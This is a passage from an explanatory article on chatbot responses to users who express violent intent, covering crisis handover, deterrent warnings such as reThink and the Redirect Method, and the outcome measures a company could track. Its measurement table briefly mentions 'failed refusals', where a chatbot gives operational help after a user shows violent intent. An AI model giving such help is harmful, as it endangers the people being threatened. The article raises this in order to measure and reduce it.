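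Handover to a crisis service is the least developed of these options. ChatGPT shows local crisis resources, but the user has to make the call. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was considering a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT, but warned that this would take time. In a real handover, the chatbot would stay in the conversation until a person answered and, with the user's permission, pass on a short summary so that the user didn't have to start again. The person who answers would also need training in handling threats against others, which crisis lines focused on suicide prevention may not provide.

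### Warnings that offer help

Two older projects have tried interrupting people online and offering them something better. Neither dealt with personal threats like Pavel's.

The reThink chatbot began running on the British version of Pornhub in March 2022. Two British child protection charities, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, developed it with the site's owner. When someone searched for terms linked to child sexual abuse, the site showed a warning, and the chatbot offered to put the person in touch with the Stop It Now helpline.

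Researchers at the University of Tasmania evaluated the chatbot's first 18 months, during which it appeared about 2.8 million times and searches for such material fell. Users asked for more information about Stop It Now 1,656 times, clicked through to its website 490 times, and called or chatted with the helpline about 68 times. That is about one call or chat for every 41,000 appearances, although one person could trigger the chatbot many times.

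The fall in searches is encouraging, but the evaluation had no comparison group, and some people may have searched elsewhere. An Australian experiment provides better evidence that warnings can deter people. Jeremy Prichard and his colleagues randomly showed warnings to some of the young men who clicked on an advertisement for "barely legal" pornography, and those who saw a warning were less likely to go on to the site.

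These studies suggest that a warning can stop many people from taking the next step, but that very few accept help. They are a weak guide to Pavel's case because someone looking for illegal images can give up the search and close the page, whereas Pavel's brother-in-law will still be at the workshop tomorrow.

For the Redirect Method, Jigsaw, a unit of Google, and its partners placed ads next to searches that suggested sympathy for the Islamic State. The ads led to videos that undercut the group's propaganda. The first trial reached about 320,000 people in eight weeks, and they watched roughly half a million minutes of video. Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein of the RAND Corporation examined a later American version and found that people clicked on the ads about as often as on ordinary commercial ones, but they couldn't tell whether the videos changed anyone's views. Viewing time shows only that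 people with extreme interests will look at an alternative, and a chatbot company could similarly mistake a long conversation with Pavel for a success.

### What companies should measure

Even if OpenAI published how many chats it ends and how many accounts it pauses or bans, the totals would measure only how often it takes those actions. A company also needs to know what happened after it took them.

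| Measure | What to count | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Return after a closed chat | Whether the user comes back, how soon, and whether the new chat is more or less violent | A user who never returns may have calmed down or moved to another service |
| Uptake of help | Calls that a helper answered, with the user's consent to count them | Clicks on a helpline link exaggerate it |
| Referral outcomes | What the police found, whether they warned the target, and any injury or wrongful arrest | Police may not report back, and an arrest doesn't prove that an attack was coming |
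| Time to a human | Minutes from the first urgent sign to a reviewer's decision | An average can hide the weekend cases |
| Failed refusals | Operational help given after the user showed violent intent | Software may miss the same replies that the chatbot got wrong |

Whether users return after a closed chat is the easiest of these questions to study properly. For users who keep going over a grievance but show no sign of acting soon, a company could randomly close some chats and redirect others, then compare what the users write over the next month. It should exclude anyone who may be about to attack, and reviewers should watch both groups. The results wouldn't show who went on to hurt somebody. But if the users whose chats were closed came back angrier than the redirected users, or stopped returning far more often, the company would have a good reason to change its rule.

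A company needs outside help to learn what came of its referrals. It could ask each police force it contacts to return a short form recording whether officers found a weapon, a plan or a false alarm, such as someone writing fiction. Even if police returned only half of the forms, the public would learn more from the results than from OpenAI's figure of 200 referrals.

The first edition of OpenAI's promised safety report will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. The automatic closures were due to start some weeks after the end of October, so the first edition can contain at most about two months of data on them. The second edition will therefore be the first to show much about how users respond.
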